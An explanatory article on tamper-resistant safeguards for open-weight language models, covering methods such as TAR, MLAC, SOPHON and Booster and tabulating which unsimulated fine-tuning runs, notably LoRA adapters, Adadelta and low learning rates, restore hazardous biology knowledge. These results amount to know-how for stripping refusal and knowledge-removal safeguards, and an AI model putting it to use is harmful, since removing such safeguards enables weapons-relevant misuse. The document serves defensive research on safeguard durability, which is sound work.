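# Do Safeguards Trained Against Simulated Model Modifications Withstand Modifications Never Simulated?

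## What is a modification that was never sampled?

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers train safeguards into these weights, such as refusing harmful requests, but other people can often remove them with a little further training. One proposed remedy is to simulate that further training before release and penalise the model whenever a simulated run removes the safeguard. Tamper resistance usually means how well a safeguard survives modification by someone with a stated budget and set of tools.

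Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied this remedy to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. They wanted the released model to lack knowledge useful for biological weapons, and they simulated six ways of putting that knowledge back, combining three recipes of training text with two learning rates. A user could download the result and train it in a seventh way, using the same text and learning rate as one of the six. The user would train a small add-on instead of the whole model, which no simulated run did. The safeguard may or may not hold against this. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that people redistribute and adapt open weights without oversight, so the provider has no later stage at which to enforce a defence.

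A developer can simulate only a handful of the practically unlimited number of runs that users can choose from, so the method's value depends on whether the safeguard holds up in the runs that were never simulated.

### Safeguards and the settings of a fine-tuning run

Two kinds of safeguard recur in this literature. A refusal safeguard trains the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place. A knowledge-removal safeguard aims to make the model unable to help even if it complies. Tamirisa and colleagues measure refusal by how often adversarial prompts still draw out a harmful answer, and knowledge removal by accuracy on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous expertise in biology, chemistry and computer security. Guessing scores 25%, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about that.

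Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. It then computes the gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to lower the loss.

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. All six simulated runs used AdamW, a very common choice; alternatives include Adadelta and stochastic gradient descent. The learning rate sets how large the changes are, and the schedule sets how that rate varies during the run. For example, the rate can stay constant, or it can climb from near zero over some "warmup" steps and then decay. Batch size is the number of examples per step, which was 64 in the simulated runs. The random seed fixes the computer's random choices, mainly the order in which the examples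 arrive, so two runs that differ only in seed finish with somewhat different weights.

A fine-tuning run can change every weight (full-parameter fine-tuning) or train an adapter. *AdapterHub* (2020), which presents a library for sharing adapters, describes inserting new weights into the model, training only those while the original weights stay frozen, and sharing the small trained part. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a widely used type of adapter, represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

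### What training minimises and what release exposes

Write θ for the weights at release, m for a modification, and m(θ) for the weights that result. Let H measure harm, for example by accuracy on the hazardous questions. Let P be the training distribution of modifications, meaning the list of simulated modifications with their probabilities. Training then looks for weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[\,H(m(\theta))\,] \;+\; \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

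The first term is the average harm after a modification drawn from P. C(θ) is the loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets how much that loss counts. The objective of Tamirisa and colleagues has this form but replaces H with a quantity that gradient methods can optimize.

If P gives a run zero probability, harm after that run adds nothing to the average, so optimising the objective does not directly reduce it. The safeguard can block the run only if the run changes the weights in much the same way as the simulated runs do. Whether that similarity is enough depends on how neural networks generalise, and the formula does not guarantee it.

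After release, the modifications people make to the model come from a second distribution, Q, instead of P. Some of Q is visible on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced family relations among 1.86 million models there. They found fine-tunes, adapters, quantized copies (the same weights stored at lower numerical precision) and, much more rarely, merges, which combine the weights of two or more models. IBM's granite-3.1 had eighteen direct children, of which five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantized copies, and 146 recorded descendants over five generations. A safeguard may therefore have to survive a series of modifications made independently by different people.

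The proportions in Q depend on whether one counts uploads or downloads. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) looks at uploaded models and reports that most generative models on the site, including image generators, rely on adapters. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) weights models by downloads and finds that supervised fine-tuning has the largest share at 21%, compared with 16% for continued pretraining and 4% for quantization. Neither count can include modifications made in private, where most deliberate misuse probably occurs. By either count, six full-parameter runs with a single optimizer cover a very small part of Q.

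Two different questions follow, and the answers can come apart. The average-case question concerns ordinary developers, who adapt a model for some harmless purpose and may weaken its safeguards by accident. It asks for the expected harm under Q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim Q}\,[\,H(m(\theta))\,]$$

The worst-case question concerns someone who is looking for a run that works. Let M be the set of all modifications within that person's budget and tools. What matters then is

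$$\max_{m \in M}\, H(m(\theta))$$

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction and argue that most stakeholders care chiefly about the worst case, since one successful adversary may be enough for a catastrophe. A low maximum over M guarantees a low average for any Q confined to M, but a low average does not guarantee a low maximum. Suppose 5% of the runs in M break a safeguard. An ordinary developer who picks one run at random has a 5% chance of breaking it. Someone who tries forty independent runs has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works, and a searcher who learns from each failure will do better.

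Measurements show the same split. Hossain and colleagues score models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they comply with harmful requests. They tested a defence called CRL, which reshapes a model's internal representations and does not simulate fine-tuning. CRL gave some protection against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the defended model averaged 0.26 and the undefended one 0.35. It gave almost none against a determined attacker, since the scores under the most damaging attack were 0.87 and 0.88. A typical developer fine-tuning on harmless data would see less harmful compliance than these averages suggest, because for each attack the benchmark keeps the most harmful result from forty trial configurations, counting only those where the model retains most of its general ability.

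One could try to close the gap by training against the worst case directly. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) starts from the classical form of that idea:

$$\min_{\theta}\, \max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,L(\theta + \delta)\,]$$

Here δ is a change to the weights, S is the set of changes under consideration, and L is the loss the defender wants to keep low. The maximum ranges only over S, and in practice the defender approximates it with simulated fine-tuning on a dataset the defender chooses. The same paper describes the attacker's dataset as unknown to the defender. Replacing the average with a maximum makes training harsher within the simulated set but does not guarantee anything about M.

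A worst-case claim therefore also means little until someone states M. Qi and colleagues compare such claims to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 certificate covers only attacks by an expert working for fifteen minutes with a limited set of common tools. Tamirisa and colleagues state a limit, assuming an adversary with reasonable computing resources who might fine-tune for 500 steps.

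### Four degrees of novelty

The table sorts modifications into four degrees of difference from the simulated ones, with the six biosecurity runs as the reference point.

| Degree | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | Only the randomness; every setting matches one that training sampled | One of the six runs again, with the examples in another order |
| Extended range | A value beyond those sampled, for a setting that training did vary | A learning rate of 0.000002, when training sampled 0.00002 and 0.00004 |
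| Unvaried setting | A feature that stayed the same in every simulated run | Adadelta in place of AdamW |
| Different kind of change | The whole procedure | Pruning, which deletes some of the model's neurons or weights |

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, uses a similar scheme. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a simulated agent that trains with friction between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test at friction 0.5 and gravity 1 is interpolation. A test with both at 0.5 combines two familiar values into an unfamiliar pair. A test at friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation. According to the survey, interpolation along an ordered quantity should be easiest and extrapolation to a new category hardest. This matters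 for safeguards because optimizers and datasets are categories. Adadelta is not slightly outside AdamW in any obvious sense, the way a learning rate can be slightly outside the sampled range.

Some modifications don't fit neatly into one category. A learning rate of 0.00003 was not used in any of the six runs but lies between two that were, so it is somewhere between a fresh draw and an extended range. A run can also be new in several ways at once. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) has a separate "mixed" test for this, in which one physical quantity stays inside its training range while another leaves it. The seventh run at the start of this section, which uses a LoRA adapter, counts here as an unvaried setting because it is still fine-tuning by gradient steps and all six simulated runs happened to be full-parameter. Someone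 who thinks of adapters as a separate technique could reasonably call it a different kind of change.

How new a modification is also depends on the developer, because a modification is new only relative to a particular P. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* observes that most existing defences target adapter-style fine-tuning and leave full-parameter runs underexplored, the reverse of the choice behind the six runs. If a safeguard's developer simulated only adapters, full-parameter fine-tuning is new to that safeguard.

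A reader who learns only that a safeguard "resisted unseen attacks" therefore cannot tell how those attacks differed from the simulated ones. Tamirisa and colleagues tested their biosecurity safeguard against 26 fine-tuning runs and describe many of them as unseen during training. Strictly, all 26 were unseen, because each lasted 500 steps and no simulated run went past 64. Some differed from a simulated run in little besides length, while others used a new optimizer or dataset. None involved pruning or merging.

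Even the people who run the tests can mistake a sampled modification for a new one. After their first release, Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so the data orders in their tests were a subset of those used in training. In that respect, the tests had not reached even the lowest of the four degrees of novelty. Qi and colleagues later showed that new seeds can matter. They reran several of the published attacks, changing only the seeds, and some of those runs recovered most of the knowledge the safeguard was supposed to keep out. A safeguard can therefore fail at the lowest degree, since the four degrees rank modifications by their distance from what the developer simulated, not by their danger.

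### The same bet in robotics

Robotics researchers made this bet earlier. Training a robot on physical hardware is slow and expensive, so they train its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, in simulation. Every simulator gets some of the physics wrong, and the performance lost in moving to the real robot is called the sim-to-real gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) reviews a response called domain randomization, which trains the policy in many simulations and randomly varies properties such as masses, friction, motor delays, sensor noise, colours and lighting. The policy maximises average reward over a distribution of simulators, just as the safeguard minimises average harm over a distribution of simulated modifications. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the hope that a wide enough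 spread of simulated conditions will bring the training distribution closer to the conditions the robot eventually meets. Roboticists have tested this on real robots for years and have recorded both successes and failures.

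## How does training against sampled modifications work?

Simulating modifications is harder than randomizing a robot simulator because each simulation is a training run, and the developer must work out how to change the original weights so that this run goes badly. The methods come from meta-learning, a branch of machine learning that prepares a model for later training.

### Meta-learning in reverse

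The best-known recipe is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) presented in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. They looked for starting weights from which a network could learn a new task in a few gradient steps on a few examples. If $L_T$ is the loss on task T and α is the step size, one step of training on T turns the weights θ into

$$\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_T(\theta)$$

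MAML then chooses θ to minimise the sum of $L_T(\theta'_T)$ over many sampled tasks. It measures the loss at the trained weights $\theta'_T$ but updates the starting weights θ. The simulated training is called the inner loop, and the update to the starting weights is called the outer loop.

Training a tamper-resistant safeguard reverses MAML's aim by looking for a starting point from which the model learns a harmful task as slowly as possible. Besides reversing the sign of the objective, every method adds a term that preserves ordinary ability, because weights full of random noise would also learn the harmful task slowly. The length of the inner loop matters more than it does in MAML, where a few steps need to produce good results, because the model must keep performing badly on the harmful task for as long as an attacker is willing to train.

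The two settings also differ in who does the later training. Someone who fine-tunes a MAML model will normally use the procedure that the inner loop simulated, because the weights were trained to suit it. An attacker will use whatever procedure the weights resist least. A narrow inner loop therefore does little harm in MAML, but it may leave a safeguard vulnerable to procedures that the loop did not simulate.

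### The first two versions: MLAC and SOPHON

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made this reversal in *Self-Destructing Models* with an algorithm called Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). They wanted BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognise a person's profession from a short biography but be hard to retrain to recognise the person's gender. In each round, the inner loop trained the model on gender for a few steps. The outer loop then adjusted the original weights to raise the average gender loss over all those steps and to lower the loss on professions.

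MLAC also strengthened the simulated attacker by training the inner loop's output layer and learning rate in the attacker's favour, an early form of learned adversary. When a question has only two answers, the outer loop can raise the loss by making the model swap them, but an attacker can recover the correct answers by swapping them back. MLAC therefore found the best rescaling of the model's outputs before measuring the loss, so that swapping the answers no longer raised it.

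The inner loop was necessary. With zero inner steps and no rescaling, MLAC reduces to an older technique for scrubbing information from a network, which did not hinder later fine-tuning. With 16 inner steps, the model learned to predict gender about as poorly as a network with random starting weights, even after up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Henderson and colleagues left new datasets, adapter layers and prefix tuning (which trains a short artificial input and leaves the weights alone) to future work, so the problem of unsampled modifications has existed since the method was introduced.

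In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to image classifiers and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. They simulated runs of 50 steps and drew the learning rate and batch size of each run at random. They then alternated between outer updates that raised the loss on the forbidden task along the simulated run and outer updates that continued ordinary training on the permitted task. They always used the Adam optimizer in the simulation, reasoning that it represents a powerful adversary.

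Neither algorithm transferred easily to large language models. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted both to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SOPHON version never produced a usable model. The MLAC version diverged until they capped its loss, and even then it reduced the model's general ability more than their own method did.

### Tampering Attack Resistance, step by step

That method is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which produced the biosecurity safeguard with six simulated runs. In the notation used earlier, where m is a modification drawn from the training distribution P, its objective is

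$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{TR}\, \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P}\,[\,L_{TR}(m(\theta);\, D_{TR})\,] \;+\; \lambda_{retain}\, L_{retain}(\theta;\, D_{retain})$$

The tamper-resistance loss $L_{TR}$ replaces the harm H. It is low when the modified weights m(θ) still do badly on $D_{TR}$, a set of hazardous text. The retain loss $L_{retain}$ replaces C, the loss of ordinary ability, and $D_{retain}$ is a set of harmless text. The two λs set the balance between these losses, and for biosecurity they were 4 and 1.

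1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn its internal activations on hazardous text into random vectors, with one fixed vector for each token (a word or part of a word). When they skipped this step, the finished model still answered 47% of the biosecurity questions correctly before any attack, compared with 28% when they included it.
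2. The program draws one of the six runs, copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps with a fresh AdamW optimizer. Two of the six runs begin on harmless text and switch to hazardous text at a random point, on average about two thirds of the way through.
3. At several points along the run, the program measures $L_{TR}$ on a batch of hazardous text that the run did not train on. The developers had set aside a fifth of each hazardous dataset for this purpose.
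4. The program computes the gradient of $L_{TR}$ at the copy's weights and uses it as if it were the gradient at the original weights.
5. The program returns to the original weights and computes the gradient of the retain loss there.
6. It adds the two gradients, weighted by the λs, updates the original weights and discards the copy. The next round starts from the updated weights. The biosecurity safeguard took 750 rounds.

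The retain loss in the fifth step has two parts:

$$L_{retain}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{retain}}\,[\,L_{LM}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2\,]$$

$L_{LM}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token. The second part penalises the model when its activations $h_\theta(x)$ on harmless text $x$ differ from those it had after the first step, when its weights were $\theta_0$. This penalty applies even if the model's predictions stay the same.

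The objective does not reward the model for remaining useful after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this because they consider it the attacker's problem if the modified model works poorly. But a harmless user whose training data contains some of the hazardous text could also end up with a poor model.

### The first-order shortcut

The fourth step is an approximation, and the method would hardly be affordable without it. The developer wants to know how a small change in the original weights θ would alter the loss after the run. By the chain rule, this gradient is

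$$\nabla_\theta L_{TR}(m(\theta)) = J^{\top}\, \nabla L_{TR}\big|_{m(\theta)}, \qquad J = \frac{\partial m(\theta)}{\partial \theta}$$

J describes how the weights at the end of the run change when the starting weights change. The run consists of gradient steps, so computing J's effect requires differentiating through all 64 of them in a model with eight billion weights. TAR instead writes m(θ) as θ plus a total change Δ and treats Δ as a constant. J then becomes the identity, and each measurement needs only an ordinary gradient.

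The shortcut has a good record in ordinary meta-learning. According to Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, the inventors of MAML had found that it worked nearly as well as the full gradient on a standard image benchmark. They also explained why. For one inner step of size α on a loss $L_{att}$, the full gradient is approximately

$$\nabla L_{TR} \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla^2 L_{TR}\, \nabla L_{att} \;-\; \alpha\, \nabla^2 L_{att}\, \nabla L_{TR}$$

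with everything evaluated at θ (the formula is theirs, rewritten for a defender's loss and an attacker's loss). The first term simply lowers $L_{TR}$ at the released weights. Together, the other two push θ towards places where the attacker's own step lowers $L_{TR}$ as well, which is exactly what a defender wants. The first-order version keeps the second term and drops the third.

In MAML both losses come from the same task, so the second and third terms are equal on average, and dropping one halves the effect without changing its direction. TAR's two losses are different functions, so there is no reason to expect the terms to be equal. The analysis by Nichol and colleagues therefore supports the shortcut less firmly here than in its original setting. Even in ordinary meta-learning, the error doesn't average out, and *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees*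 (2024) describes the resulting bias as irreducible.

### Many samples from one run

The expectation in TAR's objective calls for many simulated runs at every outer update. Running them separately would take a lot of compute, so Tamirisa and colleagues take several samples from each run. The weights 4 steps into a 64-step run are exactly what an attacker who stopped after 4 steps would have, so the run contains a complete run of every shorter length. If the loss is measured at every fourth step, as in their example, 64 steps of fine-tuning yield sixteen samples. Sixteen separate runs of the same lengths would take 544 steps. MLAC and SOPHON had already summed the loss along the whole inner run, though without presenting the points as separate attacks.

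These samples are not independent. The weights after 40 steps are the weights after 36 steps plus four more updates, so the two share nearly their whole history. All sixteen also share one dataset recipe, one learning rate and one ordering of the examples. If that ordering happens to suit the defence, all sixteen losses will tend to be low together. For n samples with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the average is only as precise as one from

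$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent samples. With n = 16 and a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure, since no one has reported the real one), this comes to about 1.2.

The gradient remains a fair but noisy estimate for the kinds of run in P, and training was less varied than the number of measurements suggests. With one run per outer update, 750 updates at sixteen points each would give 12,000 measurements from 750 runs. If the program drew the six settings equally often, each came up about 125 times. But run length varied throughout the range from a few steps to 64. Training covered run length more densely than any other setting, and it is also the setting an attacker can most easily take beyond the sampled range.

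To reduce the noise, Tamirisa and colleagues measured every point of a run on the same batch. They kept this batch out of the run's training data because Nichol and colleagues had found that first-order methods do worse when the two overlap.

### Cross-entropy or entropy

The developer must also choose what to measure after the run. Fine-tuning lowers cross-entropy, which for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. An obvious defence is to maximise cross-entropy, as MLAC did, but it has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues found that its gradient with respect to the model's raw outputs is the predicted probability minus the true one. This gradient grows as the model gets worse, so each successful outer update is followed by a larger push in the same direction, and training easily diverges.

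SOPHON replaced cross-entropy with losses whose gradients shrink as the defence succeeds. One is −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and it flattens out as p approaches zero. This loss needs labelled examples and blocks one particular task. For example, it can block the prediction of race from photographs of faces while leaving other uses intact. Another loss trains the model to give every answer equal probability. It needs only the inputs and blocks every classification task on them.

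For hazardous knowledge, TAR maximises the entropy of the model's predictions after the run:

$$L_{TR} = -S(p), \qquad S(p) = -\sum_{v} p_v \ln p_v$$

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the target is the same uniform distribution as in SOPHON's second loss. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. A model at this maximum has a cross-entropy of about 11.76 on any text, so holding entropy there also keeps the attacker's loss from falling.

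Tamirisa and colleagues compared maximising cross-entropy with maximising entropy over 750 outer updates. With cross-entropy, the attacker's loss jumped during the first inner steps and then quickly fell, so a slightly longer attack would have succeeded. With entropy, the defence held at more and more of the simulated steps as training went on, until it held at all 64.

Part of the explanation may be that a huge loss at a few early points can raise the average as much as a moderate loss at every point. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues capped the cross-entropy in this comparison. The formula that Deng and colleagues derived for the gradient suggests another part. When a model is confidently wrong, the attacker gets a large gradient towards the right answer and can use it in the first few steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues support the advantage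 of entropy with loss curves and an intuition but don't prove it, so it is an experimental result for the model and data they used.

Refusal safeguards need a different loss because the aim is to preserve a preference for refusing rather than erase knowledge. After the simulated runs train the model on harmful answers, the outer loop applies direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that falls as the model favours refusals over harmful answers more strongly than a reference model does. This version used 100 outer updates and three learning rates.

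### One outer update in numbers

A model with a single weight θ is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it answers one hazardous question with two options and chooses the right answer with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. A successful initial safeguard would leave the model at θ = 0, where it is guessing.

The simulated attacker minimises −ln p by gradient descent. The slope of that loss with respect to θ is −(1 − p), so with a learning rate of 1, each step adds 1 − p to θ. The outer loop measures negative entropy after each of two steps. For this model, the gradient of negative entropy is θp(1 − p), which is zero when the model is guessing (p = 0.5).

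| Point in the run | θ | Probability of the right answer | Gradient of $L_{TR}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 0 | 0.500 | not used |
| After step 1 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.118 |
| After step 2 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.182 |

The two gradients average 0.150. Suppose the retain loss is ½(θ − 0.2)², so that ordinary ability is best at θ = 0.2. Its gradient at θ = 0 is −0.2, which pulls the weight upwards. With TAR's weightings of 4 and 1, the combined gradient is 4 × 0.150 − 0.2 = 0.40. An outer learning rate of 0.5 then moves the original weight from 0 to −0.20.

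If the attacker repeats the two steps from the new starting point, the probability of the right answer ends at 0.68 instead of 0.71. The safeguard has become slightly harder to remove, with some loss of ordinary ability. But a third step raises the probability to 0.75, higher than the original two-step attack reached. In this model, protection against attacks of the simulated length is weak evidence of protection against slightly longer ones.

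In the example, the first-order shortcut moves θ in the right direction but about twice as far as the full update would. The shortcut ignores that an attacker who starts closer to the goal takes smaller steps, so raising the starting weight by 0.01 raises the final weight after two steps by only about 0.006. Accounting for this reduces the average gradient from 0.150 to 0.096, and the full update would have moved θ to −0.09.

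Maximising cross-entropy instead would push θ down with a gradient of size 1 − p. If the attacked weight were already at −3, where the model is 95% sure of the wrong answer, the gradient would be 0.95 and would keep growing as the weight fell. Maximising entropy would push the weight back up, towards the point where the model is guessing.

With one weight, the only available defence is a worse starting point for the attacker. A network with billions of weights may also contain regions where the attacker's gradient on one batch of hazardous text doesn't help with the next, and the outer loop can search for them. It is hard to tell from the loss alone whether the loop has found such a region or only a worse starting point. Tamirisa and colleagues found that lengthening the simulated run from 8 steps to 64 made the protection last longer, which is consistent with either explanation.

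### Booster's single step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, developed a much cheaper simulation at about the same time as TAR. It replaces the inner run with one step of fixed length α:

$$\min_{\theta}\; f(\theta) + \lambda \left( h(\theta) - h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla h(\theta) \rVert}\right) \right)$$

Here f is the loss on harmful prompts paired with safe answers, and h is the loss on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers. The bracketed term is how much one step of harmful training lowers h. Booster keeps this drop small, whereas TAR uses the value of its loss after the run.

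The algorithm again ignores the effect of θ on the step itself, so each update needs three gradients: one for f, one for h at the current weights and one for h after the step. Training Llama-2-7B took 1.86 hours, compared with 0.54 hours for plain fine-tuning. An outer update in TAR with sixteen measuring points needs about eighty gradients.

Penalising the drop in harmful loss can push the model towards the harmful answer, as the one-weight model shows. At θ = 0, a step of 0.1 lowers the harmful loss by 0.049. At a higher θ the same step lowers it by less, because the loss is already small. With λ = 5 and an outer learning rate of 0.5, Booster's second term by itself would therefore move θ up by about 0.06, towards the harmful answer. Only f, the safety training, works against this. Huang and colleagues report something similar in their real experiments, where the model starts with a relatively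 low harmful loss that then falls slowly during fine-tuning. The method preserves a refusal, and there is no reason to expect it to remove knowledge.

The simulated step also has to be short. The fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers to 8% of the test prompts with α = 0.1 and to 72% with α = 0.5, which was worse than with no simulated step. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a long step no longer resembles real fine-tuning.

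Their setting makes a narrow simulation easier to justify. They assume a company that fine-tunes its model on data its customers upload. The company chooses the optimizer, the learning rate and the number of steps, so customers control only the data. With an open-weight model, the user makes all these choices. The table compares what three of the methods sampled. For TAR, it lists the biosecurity settings.

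| Method | Simulated change | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPHON | 50 steps | Learning rate (five values from 0.000001 to 0.01), batch size (50 to 250), whether the last layer started afresh | Adam; training of the whole model |
| TAR | 64 steps | Three text recipes, two learning rates, run length up to 64 | AdamW; batch size of 64; no warmup; training of the whole model |
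| Booster | One step of length 0.1 | The batch of harmful examples | Step length; LoRA adapters |

SOPHON's learning rates span a factor of 10,000 and TAR's a factor of two, so a rate outside TAR's range can still be within SOPHON's. Booster has no optimizer or schedule to vary. Its simulated step is, to a linear approximation, the most harmful change possible within a distance α of the current weights. The step therefore represents all short moves, whichever optimizer might produce them, but it stays close to the current weights. Full simulated runs go much further, but only along a small number of paths.

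### Methods from 2025 and 2026

MLAC, SOPHON and the original TAR are now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods keep the simulated attack in some form. Many follow Booster in making it short. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a version for knowledge removal that looks for the worst small change to the weights. A linear approximation gives a formula for this change, so no fine-tuning run is needed. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) keeps Booster's simulated step, which changes the weights, and also trains the model to behave safely under the worst shift of a given size in its internal activations.

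Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, change the goal as well. They let a single gradient on harmful data, $g_a$, stand in for the attack and compare it with the gradient on harmless data, $g_b$. Their main loss term is the cosine similarity of the two:

$$L_{sd}(\theta) = \frac{g_a(\theta) \cdot g_b(\theta)}{\lVert g_a(\theta) \rVert\, \lVert g_b(\theta) \rVert}$$

The first loss term makes the gradients on harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions, so each step that improves the model on harmful data damages it on harmless data. A second term raises the loss on harmful data, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. A third term trains the model to refuse. The attacker may still remove the refusals, but should be left with a model that no longer works.

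This loss contains gradients, so minimising it would again require second derivatives. Wang and colleagues estimate them by moving the weights a tiny distance and seeing how the gradients change, and they prove a bound on the estimate's error. The bound applies only at the current weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the gradients still oppose each other after an attacker has taken many steps. They also describe a concurrent method, CTRAP (2025), which simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to collapse into producing a fixed token.

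*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* still relies on full simulated runs for language models. For image generators, a 2025 method called Meta-Unlearning tries to stop users from teaching a model a concept that its developer removed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that Meta-Unlearning differentiates through its simulated attacks without the first-order shortcut and takes about two hours on a GPU with more than 40 gigabytes of memory. The paper proposes a competing method that simulates no attacks and takes about six minutes on consumer hardware. It also argues that Meta-Unlearning prepares only for specific attack patterns, and that its self-destruction can't distinguish malicious fine-tuning from legitimate adaptation.

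## Which new training runs did the developers' own tests cover?

TAR has the most detailed developer tests of any early method. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked their biosecurity model with 26 kinds of fine-tuning run, repeating each with three random seeds and averaging the results. After these runs, the model answered 35.2% of the hazardous biology questions correctly on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and 25% for guessing. The results were sharply split, with some runs recovering almost none of the lost accuracy and others recovering almost all of it.

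### Six simulated runs and 26 test runs

| Setting | Simulated runs | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Pile biology text; Camel biology text; harmless text, then Pile text | Pile biology text; harmless text; a held-out hazardous dataset; Pile text, then harmless text |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 and 0.00004 | The same two, and 0.000002 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW, schedule-free AdamW, Adadelta, SGD with Nesterov momentum |
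| Schedule | No warmup | No warmup, 30 steps of warmup, warm restarts |
| Batch size | 64 | 32, 64 and 128 |
| Weights trained | All | All, or a LoRA adapter |
| Steps | 64 | 500 |

Another language model picked 7,558 passages on cellular biology from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Camel is a separate biology dataset, which the tests left out. The held-out dataset is the 598,933 passages of hazardous biology text that accompany the WMDP questions. A schedule with warm restarts gradually lowers the learning rate, then resets it to its starting value.

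The test runs also reversed the order that the mixed recipe followed in training, taking 200 steps on hazardous text and then 300 on harmless text.

Excluding run length, the values in the right-hand column allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 different runs. The 26 tests make up 3% of these, and six simulated runs would make up 0.7%. The 864 is an undercount because it includes only one adapter configuration and only the datasets the developers had.

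The tests also almost always changed one setting at a time. If the basic run is AdamW on the Pile text, with no warmup, batches of 64, every weight trained and either of the two simulated learning rates, then 25 of the 26 tests either used that run or changed one setting in it. The other test combined the low learning rate with a warmup. Of the 864 possible runs, 839 change two or more settings, and the developers tested only that one. The tests therefore can't show whether training an adapter with Adadelta, for example, does more damage than either change on its own.

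The test list was not fully independent of the method's development either. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early on and added others when they found runs that broke intermediate versions. They added the mixed recipe to the simulated set because an earlier version had failed against it. The developers deserve credit for making the test suite harder by adding attacks that worked. But once they have adjusted the method in response to those attacks, resisting them is weaker evidence that it will resist attacks nobody has thought of yet.

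### Results by degree of novelty

The next table gives the percentage of hazardous questions that the three protected models answered correctly after each run. Every run was also longer than the simulated runs. The first number in each pair is for a learning rate of 0.00002 and the second is for 0.00004, except in the row for the low learning rate.

| What changed, apart from length | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
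|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 28, 25 |
| Hazardous text, then harmless text | 30, 28 | 38, 23 | 27, 28 |
| Harmless text only | 24, 24 | 31, 24 | 30, 31 |
| Held-out hazardous dataset | 24, 24 | Not run | Not run |
| Warmup | 25, 25 | 25, 23 | 29, 25 |
| Warm restarts | 53, 52 | 25, 25 | 33, 36 |
| Batch size of 32 | 25, 28 | 28, 23 | 28, 24 |
| Batch size of 128 | 26, 24 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
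| Schedule-free AdamW | 25, 28 | 24, 25 | 32, 24 |
| SGD with Nesterov momentum | 24, 25 | 24, 23 | 26, 24 |
| Adadelta | 43, 44 | 29, 30 | 24, 28 |
| Learning rate of 0.000002, without and with warmup | 60, 61 | 27, 30 | 25, 26 |
| LoRA adapter | 68, 62 | 38, 32 | 36, 34 |
| *Undefended model* | *70.5* | *47.8* | *46.4* |

In biology, eighteen runs ended between 24% and 30%, and the other eight ended between 43% and 68%. The average of 35.2% falls between the two groups and depends on how many runs of each kind the developers listed. For someone who can try several runs and keep the best, the relevant figure is the LoRA adapter's 68%, only 2.5 points below the undefended model.

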